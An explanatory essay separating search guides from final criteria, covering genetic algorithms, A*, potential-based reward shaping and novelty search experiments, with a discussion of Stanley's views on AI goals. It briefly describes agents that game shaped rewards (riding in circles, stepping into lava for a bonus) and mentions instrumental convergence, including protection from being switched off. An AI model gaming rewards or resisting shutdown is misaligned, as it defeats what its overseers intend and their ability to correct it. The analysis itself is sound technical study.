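# Search guides and final criteria: what stepping-stone arguments show about fixed goals

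## Two jobs an objective can do in a search

A search is a procedure for finding something good among more possibilities than anyone could examine one by one. An engineer who tries one wing shape after another is searching, and so is a program that breeds controllers for a walking robot. Most searches have an objective, a stated aim that usually comes with a score for how close an attempt is to meeting it. The objective can do two jobs. It can rank unfinished attempts to decide what to try next, and it can judge finished results. Programmers commonly use a single score for both, which makes it easy to forget that the jobs are separate.

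Research in evolutionary computation, which borrows its methods from natural selection, has challenged that habit. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011) that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves," because the score improves for a while and then leads the search into a dead end. Some readers go further and conclude that a capable, inventive system cannot keep a fixed goal. Whether the evidence supports that conclusion depends on which of an objective's two jobs it concerns.

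### The search loop

Most searches repeat the same few operations. The search produces candidates, which are anything it might build on, such as designs, programs, plans or controllers. It selects some to develop further and may store some for later. Eventually it stops and returns a result.

The genetic algorithm is a standard case. Forrest and Mitchell (1993) describe its simplest version in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* The program starts with a random population of bit strings, rows of ones and zeros that serve as chromosomes. A function gives each string a number, its fitness. The program makes extra copies of the high scorers and deletes low scorers, then varies the remaining strings by flipping single bits (mutation) and exchanging stretches between two parents (crossover). It repeats these steps with each new population.

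The search guide is the score or rule that decides which candidates the search keeps and develops further. It applies at selection, and also at storage if the search uses its archive (the store of earlier candidates or behaviours) for new starting points. The final criterion is the standard for ranking or accepting finished outcomes. It applies at the end of the loop, where it determines whether the search may stop and, if time runs out first, which of the candidates found so far to return.

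A textbook genetic algorithm uses the fitness function both to select parents and to choose the final winner. Using closeness to the final criterion as the search guide in this way is target-following. It seems so natural that it hardly looks like a choice, but it assumes that a rise in fitness brings the search nearer to its objective. Lehman and Stanley call the fitness function a heuristic, or rule of thumb, because a rise in fitness doesn't guarantee this. The programmer doesn't have to rely on that assumption, since selection and final judgement are separate operations and can use different standards.

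### A maze with six cells

Suppose a walker starts in cell S of a small maze and has to find cell G. Walls block most of the direct routes, so a cell's straight-line distance to G is a poor estimate of how far the walker must go from there. The table gives both distances.

| Cell | Opens onto | Straight-line distance to G | Fewest links still to walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, B | 5 | 4 |
| A | S | 3 | 5 |
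| B | S, C | 6 | 3 |
| C | B, D | 7 | 2 |
| D | C, G | 4 | 1 |
| G | D | 0 | 0 |

The first example is a greedy search, which moves to a neighbouring cell only if that cell is closer to G in a straight line. The neighbours of S are A, at distance 3 from G, and B, at distance 6, so the search moves to A. The only way out of A leads back to S, which is farther from G, so the search stops. It is now closer to G in a straight line than it was at S, but one link farther away along the path.

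An archive search does better with less information. It uses distance only to recognise G, the cell where the distance is zero. It stores every cell it has visited and on each round tries any unvisited neighbour of any stored cell. The maze has only five cells besides S, so the search finds G after at most five new cells, or four if it never tries A.

A mixed search stores everything but always tries the unvisited neighbour closest to G. It visits A, finds nothing beyond it, takes B as the only remaining option, and continues through C and D to G. That makes five new cells, one more than if it had skipped A. The greedy search failed because it combined the same guide with a rule that excluded B. How much harm a guide does therefore depends on the rest of the loop. Storing everything does not fully prevent that harm. If A led to a thousand dead-end cells, all closer to G than B is, the mixed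 search would visit all of them before trying B.

The last two columns of the table show why straight-line distance is such a poor guide here. A good guide would prefer cells with a short walk left. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reviews a 1995 proposal by Jones and Forrest to measure a problem's difficulty by how well fitness tracks the real distance to the goal. In the maze, leaving out G itself, straight-line distance and remaining links correlate at −0.4, so cells that look nearer to the goal tend to have a longer walk left.

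None of this touches distance as a standard for results. Distance puts G above A, and it does so in the greedy search that never saw G just as in the archive search that found it. Suppose the archive search runs out of time when it has visited only A, B and C. If the aim is to end up as near to G as possible, it should hand over A. If someone then grants it more time, it should carry on from C, the worst of the three by distance. There is no contradiction in saying both, because the two recommendations answer different questions. (If only arrival at G counts, then A, B and C all fail equally. That would be a stricter final criterion, and distance would be no better a guide to it.)

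### Stepping stones and deception

B, C and D are stepping stones, meaning intermediate candidates that can lead a search to a wanted outcome, whether or not they resemble it. A is not one in any useful sense, because the search can only continue from A by undoing the move that led there. Stepping stones may well lower the score. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, identify this as the central difficulty, because a fitness function that rewards closeness to the goal discards candidates that must first move away from it.

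Lehman and Stanley's everyday example is the woven finger trap. To escape, a person must first push their fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck. The direct approach, pulling them apart, achieves nothing. Their biological example is the flatworm, an ancestor of humans that bears little resemblance to them. A judge who scored flatworms for likeness to humans would have had no reason to favour them. The examples differ because anyone can learn the trick of the finger trap and include it in the score, whereas with an ambitious objective, nobody may know the stepping stones until after the search has succeeded.

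Deception occurs when following an objective's score leads the search away from the objective. The literature uses the word in a looser and a stricter sense, and the stepping-stone argument uses the looser one. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time, and they explain that a deceptive objective function actively points the wrong way. The looser sense also covers a score that is flat almost everywhere, which defeats a reasonable algorithm without giving it any direction. The maze fits the stricter sense because its score leads in the wrong direction.

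David Goldberg introduced the stricter meaning in 1987 for genetic algorithms. It depends on the building blocks hypothesis about how these algorithms succeed. A pattern such as 1*0 stands for all strings with a one in the first place, a zero in the third and anything in between; a low-order pattern fixes only a few places. As Forrest and Mitchell describe the hypothesis, the algorithm first detects which low-order patterns score well on average and then joins them by crossover into longer ones. A problem is deceptive in Goldberg's sense if the good low-order blocks, once joined, do not lead to the best string. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) describes the extreme version for a function with a single best string, in which the best-scoring low-order blocks all match a string that differs from the best one in every bit.

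A three-bit example shows how an objective can score the best string highest and still lead a search away from it. Let a string score 10 if it has three ones, 0 if it has two, 6 if it has one and 9 if it has none. The best string is 111, but strings that begin with 0 average 5.25 and strings that begin with 1 average 4. By symmetry, the same is true of the other two positions. When any two positions are fixed, strings with 00 there average 7.5, those with 11 average 5, and those with 01 or 10 average 3. An algorithm that builds strings from the bits with the highest averages therefore produces 000, which scores 9.

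A problem can be deceptive under one definition and not the other. Distance plainly misleads the greedy search in the maze, but Goldberg's definition does not apply there because the maze has no bits and no crossover. The three-bit function is fully deceptive by Goldberg's definition but not by Lehman and Stanley's, because it has only eight strings and any sensible program would soon try them all. Lehman and Stanley say that their definition departs from his. A theorem about deception in Goldberg's strict sense therefore does not carry over to the stepping-stone argument without further work, and the same is true in reverse.

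A search can fail for reasons other than its objective. Forrest and Mitchell re-examined a set of functions on which a genetic algorithm had done strikingly badly, worse than iterated hillclimbing, a method that keeps making small improvements and starts afresh when it gets stuck. They traced the poor results to several independent factors and warned against theories that consider only deception. Lehman and Stanley partly agree. They accept that the choice of representation, parameters and search operators also affects the outcome, and they blame the objective function only when those choices are reasonable, though it can be hard to check whether they are.

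### Ends, means and the question at issue

The distinction between criterion and guide is similar to an older one in philosophy, between intrinsic and extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Writers on AI mostly use "terminal value" for something an agent values for its own sake, and contrast it with instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it leads to. Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* treats "terminal" and "intrinsic" as synonyms. Some philosophers would object to this. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate being valuable as an end from being valuable because of internal properties. In the sense that matters for goals, terminal value is value as an end.

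Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, formalizes the distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. He describes a simple decision-maker with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, and a table that gives the probability of each outcome for each action. In his example, a man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability, so it is 0.9 for giving penicillin and 0.3 for withholding it. Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and Yudkowsky compares confusing them to a type error in a program. Penicillin does not appear in the utility function. If the man came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, he would stop wanting to give it,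 but he would want to save his sister as much as before.

On this account an instrumental value is only "an aid to the efficient computation of plans". It saves the planner from working everything out afresh, and the planner should drop it wherever the regularity behind it fails. The Alignment Forum's chess example comes close to a search guide. A simple program tries to maximise the value of its pieces three turns ahead, as a means to winning. If giving up the queen would force checkmate in six moves, the program would reject the winning move because it loses a valuable piece. A programmer who noticed this would change the piece count or make the program look further ahead, but would keep winning as the goal.

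The parallel has limits. A planner who revises a belief about penicillin also revises the plan, but a search guide written into a program keeps steering the search after it stops being useful, which is how the greedy search gets stuck in A. Also, not every final criterion expresses a terminal value. An engineering firm accepts a bridge design for the sake of traffic and revenue, and a maze program need not value anything. But when an agent has terminal values, they supply the final criterion for its searches.

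In the maze, showing that the objective misguides the search gives no reason to stop judging outcomes by it. Distance sent the greedy search to the wrong cell, but G is still the cell to find. This is one small case with a goal fixed in advance, and it proves only that an objective can guide a search badly and still be a sound final standard. Someone might still argue that this is impossible in richer settings, or that fixed final standards have faults of their own.

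The answer matters for AI because some people, including Stanley, infer from the stepping-stone argument that inventive machines will not hold fixed goals. In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira on the podcast Doom Debates, Stanley said that a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, is "not going to organize itself to just set goals and achieve them" (quoted in *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates a review*). He expects it to explore whatever it finds interesting. He also doubted instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. But he called open-endedness "a different kind of danger", and he thinks that people who picture future AI as an optimiser are preparing for the wrong danger.

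## How to tell which job an objective is doing

Stanley predicts what goals an inventive machine will hold based on how searches make discoveries. To check that inference, we need to tell whether a score in a particular system guides the search or judges what it finds. The score's name doesn't help, because programmers use "fitness", "cost", "reward" and "objective" for either job, and a single number often does both.

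### The verdict test

The first step is to list what decides selection, storage, stopping and the final choice in the search. A score that affects only selection and storage is a search guide. Stopping needs more care, because a guide can end a search even when no one has accepted the result. The greedy search in the maze, for example, stopped at A, which was not the cell it had to find.

The next step is to rank two finished outcomes by the current standard, then change one score, leave everything else as it was, and rank them again. The score is part of the final criterion if the order changes, and a guide if only the course of the search changes.

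Changing the search can change the result without changing the verdict. The result is whatever the search returns. The verdict is the ranking of two given outcomes, regardless of whether or how a search found them. Replacing the greedy search with the archive search changed the result from A to G, but straight-line distance ranks G above A in either case. The two are easy to confuse because an observer usually sees only results, and a search with a misleading guide can return exactly what a search with a different standard would.

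When a program uses one number in several places, a tester can give each place its own copy and change the copies one at a time. The program's final criterion may also differ from that of the person who runs it. For example, the program may return its highest-scoring candidate when the person would reject it. Each criterion then needs its own test.

If changing a score reverses the order of even one pair, the score is part of the criterion. Finding a pair whose order stays the same proves much less, because the same change might reverse another pair. Showing that a score is only a guide requires examining how the program uses it or proving that no pair can be reversed. The algorithm's structure is enough for the route-finding algorithm A*, but bonuses added to a learning agent's reward require a theorem.

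### A* and a misleading estimate

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A* (pronounced "A star") as a way to find the cheapest route from a start to a goal. Their illustration is a map of cities in which every road has a cost. For each city n that it has reached, A* computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cheapest cost from n to the goal. The airline distance to the goal is one such estimate.

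A* uses f to choose which city to explore next and a separate goal test to determine when to stop. At each step, it selects the unexplored city with the lowest f and looks up its neighbours. For each city, it stores the lowest cost found so far and a pointer to the previous city on that route. When it selects a goal city, it stops and follows the pointers back to recover the route.

Suppose there are only two routes from S to G. S–X–G costs 2 + 2 = 4, and S–Y–G costs 2 + 3 = 5. The estimated remaining cost is 4 at X, where the true cost is 2, and 2 at Y, where the true cost is 3. After A* explores S, X has an f of 2 + 4 = 6 and Y has an f of 2 + 2 = 4, so A* explores Y next and reaches G at a cost of 5. The remaining cost at G is 0, so its f is also 5, which is lower than X's 6. A* therefore selects G and, since G is the goal, returns the route that costs 5.

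For the verdict test, the finished outcomes are the two routes. If the bad estimate at X is lowered from 4 to 2, A* returns S–X–G instead, but the route that costs 4 was already better than the one that costs 5. The estimate is therefore a guide, because it changes which route the search returns but not which route is better. The criterion is total cost.

The corrected version also shows why the list should include stopping as a separate item. X and Y now tie at 4, and A* may explore Y first. It then reaches G at a cost of 5 but does not stop, because it applies the goal test only to a city it selects, and X still has a lower f than G. It explores X, finds a route to G that costs only 4, replaces the stored route and then stops. If a program stopped as soon as it reached G, that stopping rule would make it return the route that costs 5.

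Hart and colleagues proved that A* always returns a cheapest route if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost and every road costs at least some fixed positive amount. The main step is to show that A* cannot stop with a route that costs more than the best one. If it were about to, there would be a city on the best route that A* had reached as cheaply as possible but not yet explored. The city's f is the true cost so far plus an estimate that is not too high, so it cannot exceed the cost of the best route. The city's f would therefore be lower than the goal's, and A* would have selected the city first.

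The estimate of 4 at X breaks the condition, so the guarantee no longer holds. But the same reasoning shows that if no estimate is too high by more than e, the route A* returns costs at most e more than the best. In the example, e is 2 and the loss is 1. Some overestimates do no harm. Any estimate below 3 at X would still have led A* to the cheapest route. Estimates that are too low are safe but tend to waste effort. With an estimate of zero everywhere, A* has no information about what lies ahead and typically explores more cities before it can stop.

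Hart and colleagues even suggest overestimating on purpose. Instead of using the airline distance as the estimate, a programmer could use the sum of the east–west and north–south distances. The search will usually still find the shortest route, often with less computation. The programmer risks getting a longer route in exchange for a faster search, but still measures how much longer it is.

Road costs do both jobs, because they enter the guide through g and also determine the total used to compare routes. Changing them, or replacing cost with another measure, can therefore change which route is judged best. Hart and colleagues discuss earlier algorithms that reach the goal in the fewest steps, which some people might count as an advantage. They reply that this treats the number of steps as the quantity to minimise. If we add a direct road from S to G that costs 6, it ranks first of the three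 routes by number of steps but last by cost. Counting steps instead of cost is therefore a change of criterion, even if the two programs look similar.

### Fitness as a heuristic

The estimate h is a heuristic, and Lehman and Stanley use the same word for the fitness function. The comparison goes back to Jones and Forrest's *Genetic Algorithms and Heuristic Search*, which argued that the two methods have a similar structure and studied fitness functions as counterparts of heuristic functions. But A*'s estimate is zero at the goal, so f is just the cost of the route, and errors in the estimate can't affect the comparison of two finished routes. A textbook genetic algorithm uses the same fitness function to guide the search and to pick the winner, so the heuristic still affects the final comparison.

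To tell which job an objective is doing, we can use one copy of it to select parents and another to make the final choice, then change one copy at a time. The deceptive three-bit function from earlier gives 111 a score of 10 and 000 a score of 9. If we keep it for the final choice but select parents by the number of ones, we replace the guide. Selection then favours each step from 000 towards 111, including strings with two ones, which the original function scores lowest. The search is much more likely to find 111, which still beats 000 by 10 to 9. If we instead keep the original function for selection but make the final choice by the number of zeros, we replace the criterion, and 000 beats 111.

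The measure mentioned earlier, which Forrest and Jones (1995) call fitness distance correlation, shows how well fitness guides a search. It correlates the fitness of candidates with their distance from the nearest best solution. If higher fitness is better, the ideal value is −1, because fitness then rises steadily as distance falls. In the three-bit function, let distance be the number of bits in which a string differs from 111. Leaving out 111, the correlation is 0.98, so fitness almost perfectly guides the search away from 111. If the number of ones is used as the fitness instead, the correlation is −1. These correlations measure how well fitness guides the search, and they don't affect whether 111 should score 10.

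Jones (1995), in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, reports that the measure reliably indicated difficulty on many problems from the literature, even though it uses no information about how a genetic algorithm works. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, presents a counterexample. The measure also requires the best solutions to be known already, so a researcher can use it to explain why a guide failed on a solved problem, but can't compute it for an unsolved one.

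Lehman and Stanley separate the target from the score more clearly than some of their slogans suggest. In evolutionary computation, they write, the objective is usually a point or set of points in the search space, such as the optimum, and the fitness function estimates the distance to it. Their example is a simulated two-legged robot that has to learn to walk. Early controllers all fall over, and a score for distance travelled may reward the one that falls the farthest. A researcher would prefer a controller that takes a few steady steps, even if the one that fell covered more ground. If the program also uses distance to make its final choice, it has the wrong criterion as well as a poor guide. Replacing distance in selection would fix only the guide, and even novelty search needs a separate check for whether it has found a solution.

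### When the guide is added to the reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In each state of its environment, the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected total reward from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. Return is the final criterion because it is used to rank finished policies.

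If the only reward comes at the goal, an agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Programmers therefore add bonuses for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping. They intend the bonuses as a guide, but the bonuses are included in the total reward used to rank policies, so they can change which policy counts as best.

Suppose an agent starts in S and can step to a checkpoint C. From C it can go back to S or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the policy that goes directly to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the policy that shuttles between S and C forever has a return of 0. Now add a bonus of 3 for every arrival at C. The direct policy's return becomes 3 + 9 = 12. The shuttling policy receives 3 on every other step, for a return of 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. The bonus has reversed the ranking of the two policies,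 so it has become part of the criterion. With a bonus of 2, the direct policy would still rank higher, with a return of 11 against about 10.5, and comparing only these two policies would not have revealed the problem.

This happened in an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Because it received a bonus for progress towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, it learned to ride in circles. Giving a bonus only once prevents this kind of accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that it can still change which course of action is better. If a door led directly from S to the goal, taking it would earn 10, compared with 9 for going through C. A single bonus of 3 at C would raise the total for the longer route to 12.

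Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. A move from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The bonus works like a loan. The agent receives an advance for entering a promising state and repays it on leaving. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses are

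[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as do the terms in Φ(s₂), leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T steps, the same cancellation leaves γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of every final state is zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀).

With γ = 0.9 and four successive states whose potentials are 0, 1, 2 and 0, the bonuses are 0.9, 0.8 and −2. After discounting, they become 0.9, 0.72 and −1.62, which sum to 0, as they should when Φ(s₀) is 0. If the agent goes back once on the way, the potentials run 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, and the discounted bonuses are 0.9, 0.72, −0.891, 0.5832 and −1.3122. These also sum to 0, so the detour earns no net bonus.

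The sum depends only on the starting state, and *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes that a policy has no influence over where it starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so if one policy was better than another by 3 before, it is still better by 3. This proves that the order is preserved for every pair of policies, which the verdict test could not prove by examples.

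*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the explanation, sometimes given for the result, that a loop earns no bonus. Every move around a loop can earn a positive bonus. Consider a state with potential −10. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays there earns −9 + 10 = 1 on every step, and an agent that leaves for a final state earns 10 at once. Staying for ever is also worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, as is waiting for any number of steps and then leaving, so the agent gains nothing by delaying.

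The guarantee requires the bonus to use the same discount factor as the return. In tasks that end, final states must usually have a potential of zero. In tasks that never end, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must stay within fixed bounds, so that the last term shrinks to zero. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that a time limit can break the guarantee by leaving a term that depends on the agent's state when time runs out. If the first episode above is cut short after two steps, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.9 + 0.72 = 1.62 because no later step cancels it. A policy that stayed in the starting state would get no bonus. If staying earned a task reward of 0.5 on each step and moving earned 0, staying would have the higher task return, at 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, but the bonus of 1.62 would rank moving above it.

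Other forms of bonus can be harmless in a particular environment. But Ng and colleagues showed that a bonus must be potential-based if it is to preserve the best policies under any rewards and transitions, apart from adjustments such as rescaling the whole reward. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. A bonus preserves the ranking of policies for every possible task reward exactly when all policies are equally good under the bonus alone. The bonus of 3 at C fails this condition, since on its own it gives 15.8 for shuttling and 3 for going straight through.

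*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the order of policies is the same whether or not the potential is correct. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from estimated distance to the goal, the kind of information A* uses in h. A poor estimate can make A* miss the best route, whereas a poor potential can mislead the agent while it learns but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

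*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example. An agent must cross a grid to a goal, and stepping into lava ends the episode. The potential is zero at the goal and more negative the farther away the agent is. Halfway there, a step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because ending the episode cancels the negative potential. Over a complete episode, the agent collects the same discounted bonus whether it dies or reaches the goal, so the ranking of policies depends only on the task's reward. However, an agent that has not yet found the goal could easily learn to step into the lava for the larger bonus. The theorem establishes which policies are best, but not that training will find one or that a trained agent will not come to value the bonus itself.

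| Case | Search guide | Final criterion | What a bad guide can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | Cost so far plus estimated remaining cost | Total cost of the route | The route returned, if estimates are too high; the effort needed, if they are too low |
| Evolutionary search | Fitness, when it selects parents | Often the same fitness, when it picks the winner | Which candidates the search ever produces |
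| Reward shaping | Bonus for apparent progress | Return from the task's own reward | Learning, if the bonus is potential-based and meets the conditions; otherwise possibly the ranking of policies too |

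## What the novelty search experiments dropped and what they kept

The best-known experiments behind the stepping-stone argument separate two uses of a fitness function: guiding the search and judging the result. Lehman and Stanley changed an ordinary evolutionary algorithm to select parents by novelty instead of fitness. This method, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It did far better than fitness-based search on problems where fitness was misleading.

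### How the algorithm works

Novelty search needs a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did when it was tested. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used its final coordinates. All the possible descriptions form the behaviour space, and distance in that space determines how different two candidates are. Two robots stuck in the same corner count as nearly identical, even if their controllers have little in common.

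The program scores a new candidate x by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared. If the new candidate's score is above a threshold, it enters the archive too. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, describe a version that raises the threshold when too many candidates get in and lowers it when too few do. The program then selects the candidates with the highest scores as parents, varies them by mutation and crossover, and repeats the cycle.

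Suppose a robot's behaviour is how far along a corridor it ends up, k is 2, and earlier robots ended at 1, 2, 3 and 10. A new robot that ends at 4 has its nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 2, so its novelty is 1.5. One that ends at 14 has them at distances 4 and 11, so its novelty is 7.5. If the goal is at 5, fitness favours the robot at 4, but novelty search favours the robot at 14. With a threshold of 6, only the robot at 14 enters the archive. The next robot to end there scores 2, because its nearest neighbours are now at distances 0 and 4.

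Novelty search normally draws parents from the population and uses the archive only for comparison, whereas the search in the six-cell maze returned to stored cells and continued from them. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) tested a version of novelty search that also drew parents from the archive and found that it progressed unreasonably slowly without further guidance.

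Lehman and Stanley argue that a search with no direction need not try everything, because a great many controllers produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than controllers. Velez and Clune (2014), in *Novelty search creates robots with general skills for exploration*, add that researchers usually design the behaviour space to have few dimensions. It also helps that simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones. This happens because Lehman and Stanley combined novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks by starting with small ones and gradually adding nodes and connections.

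The method has changed little. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) still uses the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours and a threshold for the archive.

None of these steps refers to a goal, which is why people describe novelty search as a search without objectives. But novelty alone doesn't show whether a behaviour solves the problem. Lehman and Stanley therefore removed the objective from selection but kept it for deciding when to stop, writing that "it is necessary to check whether each individual meets the goal criteria."

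### The maze experiment

The robot in the maze experiment had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicated the direction of the goal. A neural network converted the readings into commands to turn and move. Each network controlled the robot for a fixed time and counted as a solution if the robot finished within five units of the goal.

Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with the same settings under three selection rules. The first used fitness, which was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. The second used novelty, based on the squared distance between final positions. The third gave every network a random score, to check that novelty search was not just random search.

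The novelty search experiments used two mazes with dead ends that led close to the goal. In the medium maze, a robot could do better than a dead end only by weaving through part of a more difficult route. In the hard maze, the search had to explore places with much lower fitness before finding the way to the goal.

On the medium maze, novelty and fitness both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty took an average of 18,274 evaluations, each a trial of one network, and fitness took 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 of 40 runs. On the hard maze, novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, fitness in 3 and random selection in 4, so fitness was no more useful than chance. In typical runs, the robots selected by fitness clustered around the dead ends, while those selected by novelty ended up all over the maze.

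These 2011 results come from small networks in two simple mazes, so they don't show what current methods can solve. They are still valuable for the experiment's design, in which only the selection rule differed between the three conditions.

Under the five-unit rule, a robot that reached the goal succeeds and one that never left the start fails, whether the program selected parents by fitness, by novelty or at random. By the verdict test, the three selection rules are therefore search guides, and the five-unit rule is the final criterion for all of them. When Lehman and Stanley report 39 successes against 3, they are counting arrivals at the same goal.

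Suppose they had also used novelty to judge the results. They remark that the robot that stayed at the start and the robot that reached the goal are equally viable by the novelty metric. Which scored higher would depend on where other robots had already been. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) point out in *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective* that the same candidate gets different scores in different generations. A robot that reached the goal early in a run could rank first, and an identical robot much later could rank near the bottom. With that criterion, the experiment could not have shown that novelty search was better at solving mazes.

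Lehman and Stanley also note that, if nobody stops it, the search can continue long after a robot has reached the goal, producing controllers that end in slightly different parts of the maze. They admit that a human observer would find these underwhelming. Their paper closes with the advice, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." In the experiment, abandoning the goal meant no longer selecting parents by their distance from it. The robots still had sensors that pointed towards the goal, and the researchers still counted only the robots that reached it.

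### The walking experiment

A maze with dead ends might favor novelty search more than most problems would, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder problem, the simulated two-legged robot described earlier. It had six degrees of freedom, two at each hip and one at each knee. Its neural network received only two inputs, indicating whether each foot was touching the ground. The robot had 15 simulated seconds to get as far as it could from its starting point, and a trial ended early if it fell.

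The fitness function was the squared distance the robot ended up from the start. For novelty search, the behaviour description recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass every second, so two gaits could count as different even if they ended in the same place. A robot that fell over in a new way could score as high as one that walked well.

Over 50 runs, the controllers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for those from fitness-based search. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8. Novelty search found a repeating, stepping gait in 80% of its runs, while more than 40% of the fitness-based runs settled on controllers that took fewer than four steps.

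Both methods were again judged by the same final criterion, but here it was a ranking by distance walked instead of a pass mark. The fitness runs also selected parents by distance, because fitness was the squared distance and squaring does not change the order of the walkers. The novelty runs used distance only to rank the results. A walk of 13.7 metres counts as better than one of 6.8 metres only because the researchers still cared about distance.

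The walking experiment is weaker evidence than the hard maze. Novelty search's results varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04 for fitness, although the difference in averages was statistically significant. The two guides also used different information, since novelty search used the robot's position at every second and fitness used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley defend the comparison because a fitness function could not have used the extra positions without favouring a particular style of walking. That is reasonable, but some of novelty search's advantage may still have come from the richer description and not from ignoring the objective.

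### When novelty is a poor guide

Lehman and Stanley varied the hard maze to find out what novelty search depended on. They used the original goal test in every variation.

| Novelty search on the hard maze | Runs solved | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Archive limited to 250 candidates | 40 of 40 | 38,324 |
| Final position recorded only as a square on a 4 × 4 grid | All, some after a restart | 117,107 |
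| Fitness used as the behaviour description | 11 of 40 | Not given |
| Two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | Not given |

The search still worked after considerable changes. Limiting the archive made no significant difference, nor did recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of only its final one. Recording positions on a coarse grid did little harm until the grid had only a few squares. Even the worst grid, with only 16 squares, slowed the search by a factor of about three but did not make it fail.

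Removing two outer walls did make novelty search fail in most runs. Once a robot could leave the maze, it could wander into the empty space outside, where each slightly different direction counted as a new behaviour. It could keep earning high scores without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for fitness-based search. The goal and the guide were the same as before, but the walls had helped by leaving robots with few new things to do except explore the maze.

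When the program used fitness as the behaviour description, it could not distinguish between robots that ended at the same distance from the goal, because fitness depends only on that distance. One such robot may be in a dead end and another on the only route to the goal. Once the program has stored the robot in the dead end, the other is no longer novel and might not become a parent. Rewarding unusual fitness values still succeeded in more runs than rewarding high ones, but it lost most of the benefit of novelty search.

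Lehman and Stanley expect novelty search to suit problems with misleading fitness functions, intuitive behaviour descriptions and natural limits on behaviour, but they do not claim that it is better than objective-based search in general. They note that it doesn't improve a solution after finding one, and suggest using an objective-based search to tune its most promising results. Woolley and Stanley later wrote that novelty search gets lost in open domains.

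### How knowledge of the goal shaped the guide

The objective still had some influence on selection in novelty search, through the choice of behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position because the task was to reach a certain place, by any route. If they had compared robots by how often they turned left, the algorithm would have run just as well, but it would have rewarded variety in turning and done little to spread the robots across the maze.

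Researchers who use the method acknowledge this dependence. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) explains that people usually design the behaviour space by hand with the task in mind. According to *Agent Spaces* (2021), exploration, diversity and the final reward all depend on the designer's beliefs.

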